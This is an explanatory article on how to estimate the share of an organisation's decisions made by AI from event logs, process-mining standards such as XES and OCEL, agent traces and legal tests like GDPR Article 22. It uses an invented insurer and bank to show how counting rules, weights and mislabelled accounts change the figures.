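# Estimating the share of an organisation's decisions made by AI from decision logs and process mining

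## What is being estimated, and from which records?

The share of an organisation's decisions made by AI is a proposed measure of how much decision-making firms and public agencies have handed to software. A decision is a choice between possible outcomes that binds the organisation, such as an insurer paying or refusing a claim, or a bank granting or refusing a loan. Most large organisations already keep records of these decisions for accounts, audits and repairs. Since the late 1990s, researchers in the field of process mining have developed methods for reconstructing from such records how work was actually done. The proposed measure would use the same records to count how often a machine settled the outcome and how often a person had any part in it.

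In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on the long-term risks of AI, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggested tracking "the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems". They are concerned that people could slowly lose influence over economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For example, a state funded by taxes needs citizens who earn, and a firm needs staff, who can strike. If AI systems take over the work, that dependence disappears, even if each one does what its operator asked.

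Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into delegating decisions to AI, even if nobody wants that outcome, because a company that keeps close human oversight will be slower and more expensive. They also expect the usual economic statistics not to show the change, since output could grow and people could live well on capital income or state transfers while AI systems made a rising proportion of economic decisions. They therefore want measures of control over those decisions, including the share of corporate decisions made by AI, "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.

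The proposal is one phrase in a list of candidate metrics. It does not define "major" or "primarily", and it names no data source or counting procedure. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, leaving as a research question how to tell AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them. Applying the word "primarily" requires an answer to that question. If an examiner reads a model's recommendation, agrees with it and signs, it is unclear whether the examiner or the model made the decision.

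Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures disempowerment in conversations between AI assistants and individual users, not in firms. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) comes closer. It suggests measuring the fraction of deployment, repair and credential actions in software operations that AI tools start, and the rate at which people override them. Starting an action is weaker than deciding it, though, since a person may still complete it. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

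### The records

The basic record is the event log, a table in which each row is one recorded step. An invented health insurer will serve as the example, and five rows of its log might look like this:

| Case | Activity | Timestamp | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1001 | Receive claim | 2 March, 09:00:04 | intake-01 |
| Claim 1001 | Pay claim | 2 March, 09:00:06 | rules-01 |
| Claim 1002 | Receive claim | 2 March, 09:00:09 | intake-01 |
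| Claim 1002 | Recommend refusal | 2 March, 09:00:12 | model-02 |
| Claim 1002 | Approve refusal | 2 March, 11:42:30 | examiner-214 |

Claim 1001 arrived and was paid two seconds later by a fixed rule, an instruction written in advance, such as to pay any covered treatment below a set price. Claim 1002 went to a learned model, a program that derives its outputs from patterns in past data. The model recommended refusal, and a human examiner approved the refusal late that morning.

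The *case* is the one item that passes through the process, here a claim. Whoever builds the log chooses what counts as a case, and that choice sets the scope of everything counted afterwards. *Data Requirements*, a guide from the process-mining software maker Fluxicon, gives the example of a service desk, where a case could be a single request or a customer with all their requests over the years. This choice can change the counts considerably. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a public log from a multinational that makes coatings and paints, covers 76,349 purchase documents but has 251,734 cases, because each line item on a document is a separate case.

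The *activity* is the step that took place. Fluxicon stresses that a log needs the history of each case. A table with one row per claim ("1002, refused") is too coarse because it shows the outcome but omits the steps that led to it, including any human ones.

The *timestamp* puts the steps in order. Many systems store only one time per step, so the log doesn't record how long the step took. In the last row above, the examiner approved at 11:42:30, but the row would look the same whether she had studied the file for twenty minutes or approved it without opening it.

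The *resource* is whoever or whatever carried out the step. This column matters most for estimating AI's share of decisions, but it is optional. Van der Aalst's *Process Mining* explains that most process-mining tools require a case, an activity and a timestamp, and can reconstruct the order of work from those alone. Where the resource column does exist, its meaning is loose. *Process Mining Manifesto*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues, defines a resource as a "person or device". The invented insurer gives its rules, its model and each examiner a separate account, which many real organisations may not do.

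Event logs rarely exist in this form already. Workflow systems, such as ticketing or order-management software, keep a history of each item's status changes (workflow data), which an analyst can often export directly. Large business databases usually have no such history. The dates and names are spread across many tables, and the analyst has to find them and assemble the log, which can leave steps out. ICPM (2019), the process-mining conference that ran a competition on the coatings company's data, notes that the log omits the approval workflow for purchase orders and invoices. If managers approved those orders, the log doesn't show it. A case with no human event in an extract may therefore still have involved a human.

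AI agents produce a denser kind of record. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and its trace is the record of those model calls, tool calls and messages. Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Mining*, turned such traces into event logs. The team, most of it at the software company SAP, built a simulated coffee shop run by four agents and had 18 practitioners place orders with it, which yielded 371 cases. In the fragment they print, a customer asks for an espresso for Max. The trace gives four events under one case number:

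- the customer's prompt;
- the start of the "Order Agent";
- a call to the model GPT-4.1, which took 691 milliseconds, read 372 tokens (word fragments) and wrote 27;
- a call to a tool named "process_order", which ran for 3.7 seconds.

The tool call commits the shop to making a coffee, and the choice most plausibly arose in the model call just before it. An ordinary event log would probably keep only one of the four rows, "order processed". Vu and colleagues observe that XES, the standard format for event logs, treats resources as "passive executors". It has a field for the name of whoever acted, but none designed for a prompt, a model version or reasoning. They add these as extra attributes, so that existing process-mining tools can still read the file. Most of the attributes follow the naming conventions for agent software in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework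 spans* and related documents.

A more detailed record can still fail to show who had authority. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records and compares what the logging methods capture. It treats permission information, such as an agent's access scope or the limits on what it may do, as separate from the agent's identity, its inputs and results, and its stated reasoning. A method can capture all of those and leave permissions out. The reader of the trace then sees that an agent issued a refund, but not whether it was allowed to.

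A separate document, the decision-rights register, lists who or what may make which decisions, and with whose approval. It covers what ought to happen. Vu and colleagues trace the idea to the management scholars Weill and Ross, who defined IT governance as specifying decision rights. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies to AI an older distinction from economics between formal authority, which an organisation grants on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever in effect determines the choice. The insurer's register might reserve every refusal for a human examiner, but if the examiners sign whatever the model proposes, the model has the real authority and they have only the formal authority. Someone reading only the register would miss this, and someone reading only the log might too, since the examiner's signature appears in both.

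### Two shares and one formula

"The share of decisions that machines make" can mean two different quantities. One is the share of decisions with *no human input*, meaning that no person did anything on the case that could have changed its outcome. The other is the share of *AI decisions*, in which a learned model or an AI agent in effect set the outcome, even if a person nominally approved it. Each share can include decisions that the other excludes. A claim paid by a fixed rule has no human input, but it is not an AI decision. If an examiner signs a model's refusals without reading them, those refusals are AI decisions even though the log names a person.

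*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a potential harm in which AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with people neither in the decision loop nor able to oversee it effectively. These two conditions are separate, because a person can be in the loop without being able to oversee anything. So a human *event* in a log, meaning a row with a person's account on it, may not reflect human *input*.

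Both shares have the same arithmetic. Number the decisions in a period from 1 to *n*. Give decision *i* a weight *wᵢ*, and set *qᵢ* to 1 if the decision qualifies (it had no human input, say, or AI made it) and to 0 if it does not. Then

**share = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)**

that is, the sum of the weights of the qualifying decisions divided by the sum of all weights. With every weight at 1 the formula is a plain count, and with each decision's money value as its weight, large decisions count for more. The units are decisions and never rows of the log. TU Eindhoven's *Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC)* describes a log of applications for yearly direct payments in which the shortest case has 24 events and the longest 2,973. In a share of events, the longest application would count more than a hundred times as much as the shortest.

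The insurer decides 1,000,000 claims a year. Its log sorts them as follows:

| Group | What the log shows | Claims | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No human event | 850,000 (fixed rules closed 800,000, a learned model 50,000) | $200 |
| B | One human approval of a model's recommendation | 130,000 | $1,500 |
| C | An examiner works the claim and also sees a model's recommendation | 20,000 | $15,000 |

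If every claim has a weight of 1, the share decided without human input is the share with no human event, which is 850,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 85%. The log by itself supports counting only the 50,000 claims that the model closed alone as AI decisions, or 5%. A newspaper could use the same log to report that machines decide 85% of the insurer's claims or that AI decides 5% of them, and the arithmetic would be correct in both cases.

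Suppose the insurer replaces its fixed rules with a learned model and changes nothing else. The share of decisions made without human input stays at 85%, but the AI share rises from 5% to 85%. An observer who tracked only the absence of people would miss the kind of change that Kulveit and colleagues want to detect, because a learned model, unlike written rules, need not reflect anyone's explicit choices about which claims to pay.

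Or suppose that the insurer keeps its rules but drops the approval step in Group B, so that the model's recommendation takes effect at once. The share without a human event rises from 85% to 98%, and the AI share that the log supports rises from 5% to 18%. The log looks the same whether examiners had read the files and sometimes overruled the model or had approved everything unread. In the first case, the insurer has given up human control over 130,000 claims. In the second, the model was already making those decisions, and 98% and 18% were the better figures even before the change.

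The records cover well the many small decisions that a firm makes every day. Process mining deals with operational processes, which van der Aalst describes as the repeated execution of activities to deliver products or services, while mergers and plant closures happen too rarely to leave much of a log. None of the million claims is a "major corporate decision" in the ordinary sense. The insurer's nearest thing to a major decision was to let a model close claims on its own, and that choice is a software setting that may not appear among the million cases.

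## What counts as one decision, and what counts as human input?

Every share calculated for the insurer so far divides by one million claims, which assumes that each claim is one decision. This is reasonable because each claim arrives as a single item and ends in a payment or a refusal. Much of what organisations decide is harder to separate into single decisions, and some theorists doubt that it can be counted at all.

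### Where a decision begins and ends

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises. These can be facts, such as a diagnosis or the price of a drug, or values, such as how much an insurer ought to spend on an unproven treatment. Because many people supply the premises, Simon concluded that hardly any decision in an organisation is one person's work, even when one person is finally responsible for it. Managers mostly act by shaping the premises used by the staff below them. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) summarises their means of doing so as training, loyalty and authority.

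In Claim 1002, which examiner 214 refused on a model's recommendation, a doctor supplied the diagnosis, a lawyer wrote the exclusion in the policy, a supervisor taught the examiner how to read it, and the model's developers chose the past claims it learned from. The log records the refusal as the examiner's alone. Dividing the credit among all of them would not work either, because if a different diagnosis or a different exclusion would each have reversed the outcome, then each fully determined it, and the shares would total more than one decision. Analysts therefore have to use a narrower method. They find the choice that bound the organisation and ask whether any person acting on that case could have changed it. The drawback is that AI can gain influence by supplying premises, for instance by summarising the medical file, without its share of decisions rising.

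Simon's scheme still assumes that there is a moment of choice to find, as does *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), a study of 25 decision processes. Its opening, reproduced on the blog Value Investing World (2007), defines a decision as a "specific commitment to action", usually a commitment of resources. A process is unstructured if the organisation has not met it in quite the same form before and has no ready set of responses. It is strategic if it is important for the actions taken, the resources committed or the precedents set. Mintzberg and his colleagues complained that researchers had neglected such decisions in favour of routine ones, which are easier to describe precisely and to analyse with numbers. Event logs are biased towards routine decisions for the same reason.

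Mintzberg later came to doubt the definition. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, argue that many decisions cannot be pinned down in time or place. When a company announces a new factory, for example, a researcher may trace the decision to the minutes of a board meeting, although the owner had made up her mind six months earlier, on a visit to the site. It may also be unclear what she committed the company to, since the same entry could record a minor choice of site or a major expansion into a new market. They quote a General Motors executive from an earlier study, who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." They also repeat a story about another large carmaker, whose top managers supposedly hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Possibly nobody had, and the car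 resulted from thousands of small choices made after someone built a clay model and someone else saw what it would mean for the engineering.

Strategic decisions are also hard to separate. Langley and colleagues describe large decisions that generate a series of smaller ones, small ones that accumulate into a large one, and questions that come up repeatedly. The chemical company Du Pont rejected a structure of separate divisions three times before adopting it in 1921. This could count as four decisions or as one that took several attempts.

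Chester Barnard, an executive whose work Simon built on, thought roughly that strategic decisions exist but are hard to observe. Langley and colleagues suggest instead that a decision is sometimes only a construct of the observer, who sees an action and infers that someone must have chosen it. On either view, analysts lack a complete list of decisions to put in the denominator.

Researchers do measure how strategic decisions are made. *An empirical foundation of strategic decision-making processes* measures a sample of 70 on nine dimensions, including how comprehensive the analysis was and how far formal rules governed it. Langley and colleagues cite a study of 150 decision processes in 30 British organisations. Research of this kind could describe the part AI played in each decision studied. It can't show AI's share of all the decisions in an organisation, because the researchers select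 from decisions that people already recognise as such and don't count the total.

An AI share computed for routine work such as claims, loans or permits can still be sound, as long as nobody presents it as the share for the whole organisation. Langley and colleagues observe that in a machine-like bureaucracy, explicit commitment is supposed to come before every action, so decisions there are easiest to identify and the records are most plentiful. A claims department fits this description, because nobody may pay a claim until a person or a system has recorded an approval. Langley and colleagues made the observation to criticise researchers who studied bureaucracies and then generalised to all organisations.

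### One loan as one decision or twelve

Even routine work leaves the choice of unit open. An invented bank handles a loan application in twelve steps, each of which has more than one possible result:

| Stage | Choices | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Does the applicant meet the minimum income? Is the identity genuine? Is there a sign of fraud? | Software |
| Assessment | Is the income evidence acceptable? Which risk band applies? Is the loan affordable? Which officer gets the file? | Software |
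| Offer | Grant or refuse? How much? Is a guarantor needed? | Loan officer |
| Completion | What interest rate? Release the money? | Software |

If the loan counts as one decision, the share made without human input is zero, because the officer took part. If it counts as twelve, the share is 75%, because software made nine of them alone.

The gap remains when the bank adds up many applications. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 fail the minimum-income test, and software refuses them at once. The other 600 go through all twelve steps. If each application counts as one decision, 400 of the 1,000 decisions, or 40%, had no human input. If each choice counts as one decision, there are 400 + (600 × 12) = 7,600 decisions, and software made 400 + (600 × 9) = 5,800 of them, or 76%. If the bank's software supplier then splits the fraud check into six smaller checks, each application that passes the income test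 involves 17 choices, and software makes 14 of them. Software's share rises to 8,800 of 10,600, or 83%, although the officers do the same work as before.

Defining a decision as a choice that *binds the organisation* removes most of this freedom. By this definition, granting a loan is a decision, but passing an applicant's identity check is not. However, a failed check can end the application, so the same step can be a decision for applicants who fail it and only a preliminary for those who pass. The cleanest rule is to count one decision for each final outcome an applicant receives, and to attribute it to the person or system that settled the step that produced it. Under this rule the bank's figure is 40%, and splitting a check into several steps doesn't change it.

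However, the rule hides the interest rate, which software set alone for every successful applicant and which could matter to a borrower nearly as much as the grant. An analyst who cares about pricing should count rates as a separate class of decision and report a separate share, because a single figure that mixes grants with rates would again depend on how many steps of each kind the bank logs.

### Kinds of human involvement

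Once the unit of decision is fixed, the number of decisions attributed to AI depends on what counts as human input. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale that engineers and psychologists still use. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

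The scale covers the middle of a case's life. People can also start a case, and they can write the rules that settle it. Only some of these kinds of involvement are acts on the case that could have changed its outcome, and so count as human input:

| Involvement | Level | Does it count as human input? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | Off the scale | No, if the person only submits it |
| Choosing among options | 1–4 | Yes |
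| Approving a proposal | 5 | Yes, if the person could in practice have refused |
| Being able to veto | 6 | Only if the person examined the case |
| Reviewing afterwards | 7–9 | Not for the original outcome |
| Setting the rules | Off the scale | No, because it is not an act on the case |

The veto is the hardest of these to classify. If an examiner has an hour to stop each payment and stops none, she may have read every file and agreed with every payment, or she may have read none of them. A payment had human input if she read the file and let the payment stand, but not if she only had the chance to stop it. An analyst can tell which happened only if the log records whether she opened the file.

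When a supervisor reverses a wrongful refusal a month later, the insurer has made a second decision, this time with human input. The original refusal still had none, and the patient may have gone without treatment in the meantime. Setting the rules is arguably the most powerful form of human involvement, since one threshold can settle thousands of claims. But it is a separate decision from those on individual claims, and counting it as human input on every claim would reduce the share without human input to zero for any system that a person had ever configured.

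A level describes how designers set up a system, which may differ from what happened in a given case. Level 5 covers both an examiner who studies each proposal and one who clicks through them. It is also hard to tell apart from level 4, as the 20-level scale in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) shows. The human holds the right to decide in ten of those levels, and the AI holds it in the other ten. A person who receives a single option from an AI and then decides is on the human side. An AI whose decision needs a person's approval is on the AI side, at the fourth of its ten levels of automation. Claim 1002 fits either description, since the log would have the same two rows whether the examiner decided with the model's advice or the model decided subject to the examiner's approval.

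Parasuraman and colleagues add a second dimension, the stage of the task, which makes Simon's premises relevant again. They divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. In the insurer's Group C, where examiners work the claims themselves, a model could select which pages of a 300-page medical file an examiner sees. Analysis would then be highly automated, though the examiner would still select the decision. Those claims would rightly count as having human input, but the model might have determined the outcome of many of them by leaving out a page.

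### The legal tests

European data-protection law has to distinguish automated decisions from human ones to determine who is entitled to protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

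The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data-protection regulators, interpreted "solely" in its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies a computer's output with no real influence on the result. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the article by having a clerk press a button. Human oversight counts only if it comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

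In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency explained its method only in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that the firms it supplied with scores made the actual decisions. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how the score arose and the agency, which did know, would not count as having decided anything.

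SCHUFA means that the step that binds the organisation and the step that settles the outcome can take place in different firms, with separate logs. The bank's log might name a loan officer even though the agency's score settled the outcome. The judgment also rests on a finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. An analyst can measure such a pattern only by counting across many cases. The insurer could use its own log to calculate how often examiners refused the claims that the model recommended refusing. A figure near 100% would be a reason to suspect that the model decides, but it would not be proof, since examiners who read every file might agree with a good model.

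Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers do so by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law, that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The Act permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, such as a right to contest the outcome.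 It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, including health data, so a British health insurer would have much to gain from classing its examiners' approvals as meaningful involvement.

These tests correspond to the share of decisions made without human input, not the share made by AI. "Automated processing" covers fixed rules as well as learned models, so all 850,000 claims in Group A would count as solely automated, including the 800,000 that involved no model. The tests are useful for defining human input because they depend on the person's authority, competence and information, whereas a log records only a name and a time. However, they are too narrow for this measure because they are designed to protect individuals, and so leave out most of the decisions that firms make about suppliers, stock and investment.

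### What each decision should weigh

So far each claim has counted as one decision, and by that count 85% of the insurer's decisions have no human event. But these claims, Group A, average only $200 and total $170 million a year. The 130,000 claims in Group B, where an examiner approves a model's recommendation, total $195 million, and the 20,000 in Group C total $300 million. Weighted by dollar value, Group A makes up only 26% of the $665 million total, and the other 74% is in claims with a human event.

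The AI share can move the opposite way. The table below assumes that the 50,000 claims a model closed alone also average $200. It shows each share twice, once treating the Group B approvals as real and once treating them as nominal.

| Share | Group B approvals | By count | By value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human input | Real | 85% | 26% |
| No human input | Nominal | 98% | 55% |
| AI decisions | Real | 5% | 1.5% |
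| AI decisions | Nominal | 18% | 31% |

If the approvals are nominal, weighting by value cuts the share without human input from 98% to 55% but raises the AI share from 18% to 31%, because the fixed rules handle low-value claims and the model's recommendations concern higher-value ones. Weighting by value also increases the uncertainty due to the Group B approvals from 13 percentage points to 29.

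The value used to weight each decision has to be the amount at stake, not the amount paid. Weighting by payment would give every refusal a weight of zero, so a model that only refused claims would be left out of the total.

Weighting decisions by money is convenient because the log already contains the amounts, but these can be a poor guide to how much a decision matters. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Handbook of Decision Making*, describe the usual idea of a strategic decision as one that is large, expensive and precedent-setting. The amounts in a claims database don't measure whether a decision sets a precedent or can be reversed. An insurer can often recover a mistaken payment, while refusing an urgent operation may do harm that no later payment repairs. Decisions could also be weighted by the number of people affected, which would give a decision about an employer's whole health plan far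 more weight than one about a single member's claim.

Weights of this kind depend on how much one decision should count relative to another, which no log can show. Suppose that Group A contains only payments, while 100,000 claims in Group B and 10,000 in Group C are refusals. For the same claims, the share without a human event is 85% if refusals and payments weigh the same, 43% if a refusal weighs ten times as much as a payment, and 7% if it weighs a hundred times as much.

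In Simon's terms, the weight is a value premise, and whoever chooses it has an interest in the result. An insurer that wants to look efficient to investors would prefer to count claims, and one answering a regulator's worries about unsupervised machines would prefer to count dollars. Patients might want refusals to weigh most. The insurer could limit its freedom to choose weights that suit it by fixing them before it computes anything and publishing the unweighted count as well. Better still, it could publish the number of decisions, the money at stake and the AI share separately for each kind of claim and outcome, so that readers who disagree with its weights can apply their own.

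## Do event logs and agent traces record whether a person or a machine acted?

Whatever weights the insurer chooses, it can't compute either share without knowing which steps people took and which software took. Its log would need to record the *actor type* of each step, meaning whether a person, a fixed rule, a learned model or an AI agent acted. The main standards for event data don't require this. They provide a field for the actor's name, and the analyst has to infer the type from a name such as "rules-01" or "examiner-214".

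### The fields of XES

Many process-mining tools can read XES (eXtensible Event Stream), the standard log format. In *The IEEE XES Standard for Process Mining*, Wynn, van der Aalst and colleagues consider the core concepts of XES a bigger contribution than its file format, because most tools now agree on those concepts. If XES lacks a concept, many logs will probably lack it too.

The core of XES prescribes very little. Logs, cases and events can each have any number of attributes. Published *extensions* give some attributes an agreed meaning. The organisational extension covers whoever acted, and IEEE's *Draft Standard for XES* (2015) gives it three fields:

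| Field | What it holds | Possible entry for the approval of Claim 1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The name or identifier of whoever triggered the event | examiner-214 |
| Role | That resource's role in the organisation | Claims examiner |
| Group | The part of the organisation it belongs to | Hospital claims |

The draft describes the extension as useful where "human actors" can cause events. All three fields hold free text. The insurer could enter "learned model" as the role of model-02, but it could also enter "decision engine" or leave the field blank.

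XES distinguishes people from software in one case, when an activity is skipped. Its lifecycle extension records what happened to an activity, such as whether it started or finished. It has one code for activities skipped by the system and another for those skipped by the user, but finished activities have only the code "complete". An analyst could therefore use the standard codes to tell whether software or a person skipped the review of a claim, but not whether software or a person did the review.

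The cost extension offers a weaker clue, since it can split the cost of a step by type. In the draft's example, the total cost of a step is 123.50 Australian dollars, including 21.40 for labour. A labour cost suggests that a person worked on the step, unless the firm charges every claim the same standard amount.

According to IEEE (2023), the current edition replaced the 2016 one, and the main change was to include all the extensions accepted by then. XES Working Group's *XES Standard Extensions* describes five that were missing from the 2016 text. They cover activities nested inside other activities, the source code location where an event arose, messages between programs, processor and memory use, and the life cycles of business documents. None of these descriptions mentions a field for actor type.

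An organisation can add its own field to record whether a person or a machine acted, because XES gives every extension the same standing, whoever wrote it. But two insurers that each invented a field would probably define its values differently, so an analyst would have to translate one set of values into the other before comparing their logs.

In XES, the insurer could declare actor type a *global* attribute, so that every event must have it. Each global attribute has a default value, which software fills in if it has to create an event whose actor type is unknown. A default of "person" would add human steps that may never have happened, so "unknown" is safer. The insurer should also avoid nesting the approver inside another attribute, because XES allows tools that don't support nesting to discard whatever is nested.

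### Several actors on one event

An XES event can't have two attributes with the same key, so it can record only one resource. The insurer's log therefore has two events for Claim 1002, one for the model's recommendation and one for the examiner's approval. An extract that keeps only the final step of each claim leaves out the model.

A newer format, the object-centric event log (OCEL), lets one event refer to several objects. These can be claims, documents or machines, and also people. In version 2.0, each link between an event and an object can have a *qualifier*, which the *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (2024) defines as the role in which the object takes part. The refusal of Claim 1002 could then be one event with four links:

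- to Claim 1002, with the qualifier "claim decided";
- to model-02, with the qualifier "recommended refusal";
- to examiner-214, with the qualifier "approved refusal";
- to a clause in the policy, with the qualifier "ground for refusal".

Every object also has a type, so if the insurer gives its examiners, models and rules separate types, the log records the actor type without an extra field. Qualifiers on the links between events and objects can show what each actor did. *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024) explains that the first version of OCEL, released in 2020, had links without qualifiers. A log in that version could show that a model and an examiner both took part in a refusal, but the links alone wouldn't show which proposed it and which approved it.

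Version 2.0 can also attach times to an object's attributes. The insurer could record which version of model-02 was running on 2 March, or the largest claim examiner 214 had authority to refuse that day. That information would help show whether she could have changed the outcome.

OCEL allows all this but doesn't require it. A log can follow the format without including any people, and whoever builds it chooses the wording of the qualifiers, so "approved" might mean a full review at one insurer and a click at another. Unlike XES, OCEL 2.0 is also not yet an official standard. According to the OCED Working Group's *OCED Standard*, the group was still working out in 2025 how to develop an official standard for object-centric data.

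### What agent traces add

The machine's steps are easier to recognise in traces of AI agents. Version 1.36 of the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI has fields for the kind of operation, the agent's name, the model requested, the model that generated the response and the tool called. A record of a model call is by definition a machine's step, so there is no need to infer this from an account name.

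These conventions have no field for human approval. Suppose the insurer's agent proposes to pay a claim and a supervisor has to agree before the payment tool runs. Unless a developer adds a field for the approval, the trace may show only a model call, a gap of some minutes and a tool call, just as it would if a slow queue had delayed the payment.

The event model that Vu and colleagues built on XES has the same limitation. Besides the four event types in the espresso order, it has one for the end of an agent's task and one for the transfer of work to another agent. Only the prompt event records what a user contributes. In a longer conversation, each message from the user becomes another prompt event under the same case number. If an agent asked whether to go ahead with a refund and a manager typed "yes", the approval would have the same event type as a customer's order for an espresso, and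 an analyst would have to read the messages to find it.

The coffee-shop experiment didn't test this because it had no manager, and a Customer Service Agent decided on refunds by itself. The log did show in detail how the agents divided the work. An average of 2.3 agents took part in each case, and the Order Agent passed work to the Inventory Agent 191 times and to the Customer Service Agent 66 times. As future work, Vu and colleagues propose combining such logs with object-centric ones so that a single record covers both human tasks and agents' decisions. An insurer whose agents prepare claims for examiners would need that combined record.

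The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that the problem is general. It compares 16 studies of agent logging on ten criteria, such as whether a method records the inputs and results of each operation, but none of the criteria covers whether a method records a person's approval. The closest is permission information, which the survey finds in only a minority of the methods. One of these methods, by Mishra and colleagues, intercepts agents' requests to outside tools at a shared gateway and links each action to the authority that someone delegated to the agent.

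Wang and colleagues also find that logs often lack the links between agents. A log may record everything two agents did without showing that one acted on the other's output. At the insurer, one agent might summarise a medical file and a second might recommend refusal based on the summary. If an analyst then found an error in the summary, they couldn't tell which refusals it had affected without the link.

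### When the account name misleads

For ordinary business logs, analysts still have to infer the actor type from the account, though the log's publisher has sometimes done much of this already. The description of the coatings company's log from the 2019 process-mining challenge lists 627 users, of whom 607 are human and 20 are "batch" users (automatic jobs), and includes a warning that the user field is sometimes empty.

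Even a well-labelled account shows only whose credentials the system accepted. Someone or something else may have used them, and this can happen in several ways:

- **Service accounts.** A service account is a login that belongs to a program. If examiners approve claims on a web page, and the page writes every approval to the database under its own account, the database log shows software where a person acted.
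- **Software robots.** These programs operate other software through its screens, as a member of staff would. If a robot uses an employee's login, the log shows a person where software acted.
- **Delegated credentials.** An examiner may let an AI agent work in the claims system on her behalf. If the system sees only her permissions, it records the agent's actions as hers.
- **Blank fields.** The source system may not have stored a user, or the analyst may have lost the field while assembling the log.

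These errors can move the insurer's figures in either direction. If the model closes its 50,000 claims in Group A through a robot with an examiner's login, those closures would appear in the log as human decisions. If the examiners' web page records all 130,000 approvals in Group B under a service account, those approvals would appear to be automated.

| Error in the log | Apparent share with no human event |
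|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Robot uses an examiner's login | 80% |
| Web page uses a service account | 98% |
| Both | 93% |

The robot's login would also reduce the AI share that the log supports from 5% to zero, because the log would attribute every claim the model closed alone to a person. With both errors, the insurer would report 93%, and no one could tell from that figure that the insurer had misclassified 180,000 claims.

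When a log doesn't record who acted, the estimate depends on how the analyst counts the blanks. If 100,000 of the claims in Group A have no recorded user, counting them as machine steps gives a machine share of 85%, counting them as human steps gives 75%, and dropping them gives 83%. It is better to keep "unknown" as a category and publish the range. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that logs in general are not neutral measurements, because software settings, employees' workarounds and missing documentation all shape them, and that an analysis should show which labels are uncertain.

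*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet specification from 2020, offers a technical remedy for the problem of delegated credentials. It covers the digital tokens that let one program act for a user or for another program, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates an examiner, the claims system can't distinguish the two. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the examiner and the agent. The insurer would still have to choose delegation when it sets up the agent, and the claims system would have to copy both names into its log.

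### A law that requires the actor type

EU financial law already requires firms to report something close to an actor type for trading decisions. Since January 2018, investment firms have had to send their national regulators a report of each transaction in shares, bonds and other instruments traded on EU markets. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing where to trade.

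If a portfolio manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and an algorithm chooses the exchanges, the firm reports the person in field 57 and the algorithm in field 59. Firms identify people by a national identifier, such as a passport number, and algorithms by a code that the firm assigns. Article 8 requires the firm to give each set of program code or trading strategy its own code, use that code consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. A regulator can therefore follow one algorithm across thousands of trades. The insurer could do the same with model-02 only if the account kept the same meaning from year to year.

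Each field allows only one entry, so if a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, Article 9 requires the firm to determine which was *primarily* responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. Article 8 has a similar rule for investment decisions that several people take together. Kulveit and colleagues don't define "primarily", and neither does the regulation, so each firm decides what it means.

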